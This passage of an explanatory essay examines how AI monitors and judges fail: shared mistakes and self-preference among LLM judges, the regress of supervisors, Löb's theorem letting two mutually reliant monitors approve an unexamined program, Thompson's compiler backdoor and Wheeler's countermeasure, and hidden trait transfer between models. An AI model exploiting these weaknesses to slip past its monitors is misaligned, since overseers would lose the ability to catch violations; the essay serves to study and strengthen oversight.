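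A model's confidence doesn't reveal shared mistakes either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult questions and found that the models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample was small, and some comparisons were not statistically significant.

### Do judges favour models like themselves?

A judge that shares a model's false belief will mark the model's mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they couldn't recognise correct answers to questions they got wrong themselves.

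In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher grades to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't remove this bias if the two models make similar mistakes.

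Judges may also prefer their own style of writing. This is hard to measure because a model that gives its own answers higher scores may have written better answers, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by having different judges rank the same medical answers without knowing who wrote them. Judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families ranked those same answers. The size and direction of the bias vary between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B was biased against its own.

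*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found no clear sign that models favour their own prose. Żatuchin, who also works for the company Rankfor.AI, reanalysed 21,828 choices that five older models made between human and AI descriptions of products, research papers and films. Models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference small enough to be chance. But every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. Switching to a judge model from another company wouldn't remove a preference that all the models share.

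None of these experiments measures how often two monitors miss the same misconduct. A developer can measure this by planting violations and counting those that every monitor misses. Monitors that receive different information are less likely to miss the same violations. If one monitor reads the assistant's emails and another compares its payments with the bank's log, a misleading note in an email can fool only the first.

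### Who checks the monitor?

A developer could have a more capable system check the monitor, and another system check that one, but the top system would be unchecked however many they added. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau argues that the need for another supervisor never ends. A supervisor weaker than its target can inspect only part of the target's behaviour, so it can miss violations in the rest. A supervisor that can represent everything a general system might do must itself be general, he argues, so it needs a supervisor too. He proves that no procedure can determine in advance whether such supervisors will still work correctly after they next modify themselves.

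The theorem depends on assumptions that a developer can avoid. It assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself in ways that can destroy the property it is meant to keep, but a developer can give a supervisor fixed code. Gumbau also treats the ability to run any algorithm as a mark of general intelligence, although an ordinary laptop has that ability. A supervisor doesn't always need to represent everything its target might do. For example, the gate that enforces the cap rule checks payments without modelling the assistant.

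The chain of monitors can end at a small, fixed checker if the target supplies a certificate. For example, before replacing itself with a new version, an assistant could submit the new code with a proof that the new version will keep the cap rule. People can verify the checker themselves because it is small. Gumbau accepts that the checker can be fast, but objects that the assistant would have to give up safe actions whose proofs are too complex. That is a real drawback and makes the check incomplete, but it doesn't require another supervisor.

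If every version must pass the checker before it runs, and no version can alter the checker, then every version that runs keeps the rule. This guarantee still depends on the checker's logic and on the machine code that implements it.

### Why a system cannot vouch for its own proofs

A proof checker uses a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference. The system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, proved in 1931, shows that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can check its proofs. A system's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove everything, including that it is consistent.

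Martin Löb proved a more general theorem in 1955. If F can prove "if F proves P, then P is true" for some statement P, then F can already prove P. So F can vouch for its own proofs of P only when it can prove P outright. The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Suppose F proves "if F proves P, then P".
2. Construct a sentence S that means "if F proves S, then P". Gödel's methods make this kind of self-reference possible, much as a program can obtain its own text.
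3. If F proves S, it can also prove that it does so, by checking the proof. S then gives P. F can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if F proves S, then F proves P".
4. Together with step 1, this gives "if F proves S, then P". That is exactly S, so F has proved S.
5. F can now prove that it proves S, and S then gives P.

Gödel's theorem is the case in which P is "0 = 1".

Löb's theorem limits how far one system can trust another's future conclusions. Suppose the assistant reasons in F and will hand its work to a successor that also reasons in F and acts only when it has proved an action safe. To approve the successor in advance, the assistant would like to prove, for every action, that if the successor proves the action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. A successor with a stronger formal system is no easier to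 trust, because trusting a system that proves everything F does includes trusting F. A weaker system can be easier to trust. For example, standard set theory proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent.

The difficulty does not arise if the successor submits a proof with each action, because a checker such as the Lean kernel can verify each proof without any general assumption about the successor's reasoning.

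The theorem also shows how two monitors that rely on each other can approve any program. Suppose monitor A approves a program if it can prove in F that monitor B approves it, and B approves the program if it can prove in F that A does. Neither has a time limit for finding a proof. Let P be the statement that both approve the program. If F proves P, both monitors will find the proofs they need and approve the program. This argument can be formalized in F, so F proves "if F proves P, then P". By Löb's theorem, F proves P, and both monitors approve a program that neither has examined. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues used similar reasoning to design programs that cooperate after reading each other's code.

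### Agents that build their own successors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013. They called agents that build successors of the same kind *tiling* agents, because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. One way round Löb's theorem is to give each successor a weaker formal system, which its builder can prove sound. But then each generation can prove less than the one before.

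Some attempts to avoid this loss lead to a different failure, called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button. If it can trust its successor to make sure someone presses it, it doesn't need to press it today. Each successor can reason the same way about the next, so nobody ever presses the button. A rule that something must eventually happen, such as the confirmation rule, can fail this way because no single delay breaks it.

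Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described *logical induction*, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Over time it comes to treat its own future probabilities as reliable. It also comes to assign a probability close to 1 to the statement that its formal system has no proof of a contradiction below a given length, even as that length grows very quickly. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because a high probability isn't a proof. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the procedure is far too slow for practical use.

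People who build proof checkers can also use a stronger system to check a weaker one. In 2006 John Harrison used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify a model of its own core. He proved that its logic is consistent when the axiom that an infinite set exists is left out. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add a stronger axiom. Anyone who doubts the full logic has at least as much reason to doubt the strengthened version, but the exercise can still reveal mistakes in the core's design.

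### An accurate system that people trust

A related result depends on the trust that people place in a system. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, prove that no AI system can have all of these properties:

- Accurate: it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
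- Trusted: some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- Human-level: whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

Applied to the cap rule, their argument is much like the earlier one about the safe program that every sound rulebook leaves out. Let A be an accurate, trusted system that judges programs, always finishes and never makes payments itself. Suppose a program pays a stranger $600 if A certifies it as safe, and otherwise pays nothing. An accurate A won't certify the program, so it never pays. Anyone who trusts A can therefore conclude that the program is safe, but A can't certify it.

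Panigrahy and Sharan prove the main theorem for the question of whether a program halts on every input. Their result also covers systems that make random choices. They give another version with a deadline of T steps, which resembles the time-budget theorem. In this version, a person who trusts A can quickly prove that a certain program won't halt within T steps, but A must decline to answer unless it runs for nearly T steps.

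The theorem is correct, but "human-level" is a very demanding standard because a system fails it by missing a single contrived problem. The person also assumes that A is accurate. A could make the same argument and conclude "if I am accurate, this program is safe", which is all that the person has shown. If A is inaccurate, the program may overspend. A person would be in A's position if the program instead paid only when that person certified it as safe.

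Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they don't claim that human reasoning is superior. Adding a checker can extend what is provable, because a second AI system that trusts A could certify the program that A can't. However, the second system fails on another program.

### Faults inherited from the tools

A checker with sound logic and correct source code can still be unsafe, because a compiler has to turn that code into machine code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the danger in a 1984 lecture. His example was a compiler for the language C that was itself written in C, so that each version of the compiler built the next. An attacker could proceed as follows:

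1. Change the compiler so that, when it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see this change.
2. Change it again so that, when it compiles a compiler, it adds both changes to the result.
3. Compile and install this version, then restore the original source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, so reading all of it would reveal nothing. But the installed compiler still adds the secret password to the login program, and it adds both changes to every new compiler it builds from the clean source. A compiler altered in the same way could make a proof checker accept any proof that contains a secret mark.

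David A. Wheeler's answer, which he published in 2005 and developed further in 2009, is *diverse double-compiling*. It requires a second compiler from a separate origin, and it assumes that the suspect compiler was supposedly built by compiling its own source code with itself:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. Call the result X.
2. Use X to compile the same source code again. Call the result Y.
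3. Compare Y with the suspect compiler's machine code, bit by bit.

X will usually differ from the suspect compiler's machine code, because another compiler produced it. But if both are faithful translations of the same source code, they do the same thing and should produce identical files when they compile that source code. If Y matches the suspect compiler, the suspect compiler's machine code is faithful to its source code. Thompson's altered compiler would fail this test, because X would not add the attacker's changes to Y. Wheeler used the method to check a version of the widely used GCC compiler and to detect a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

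Each compiler must produce the same output every time it is given the same input, and people still have to read the source code, because a match doesn't show that the source code is safe. The second compiler can have bugs, or even a backdoor, as long as they don't affect the test. To pass the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. The test therefore depends on the compilers not sharing a fault, just as using two monitors depends on the monitors not sharing one.

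It's hard to apply this test to a monitor that is a neural network. Separate training runs usually produce different weights, so a bit-by-bit comparison wouldn't work, and nobody can tell from the training data exactly what the network will do. A trained monitor can also inherit faults from the models used to build it. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. Another model trained on these numbers came to prefer owls too, though the lists never mentioned them. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models. A developer who uses the target to label training data for its monitor may pass on faults similarly. Using a different base model for the monitor should reduce that risk, but it won't remove the mistakes that models from different companies already share.
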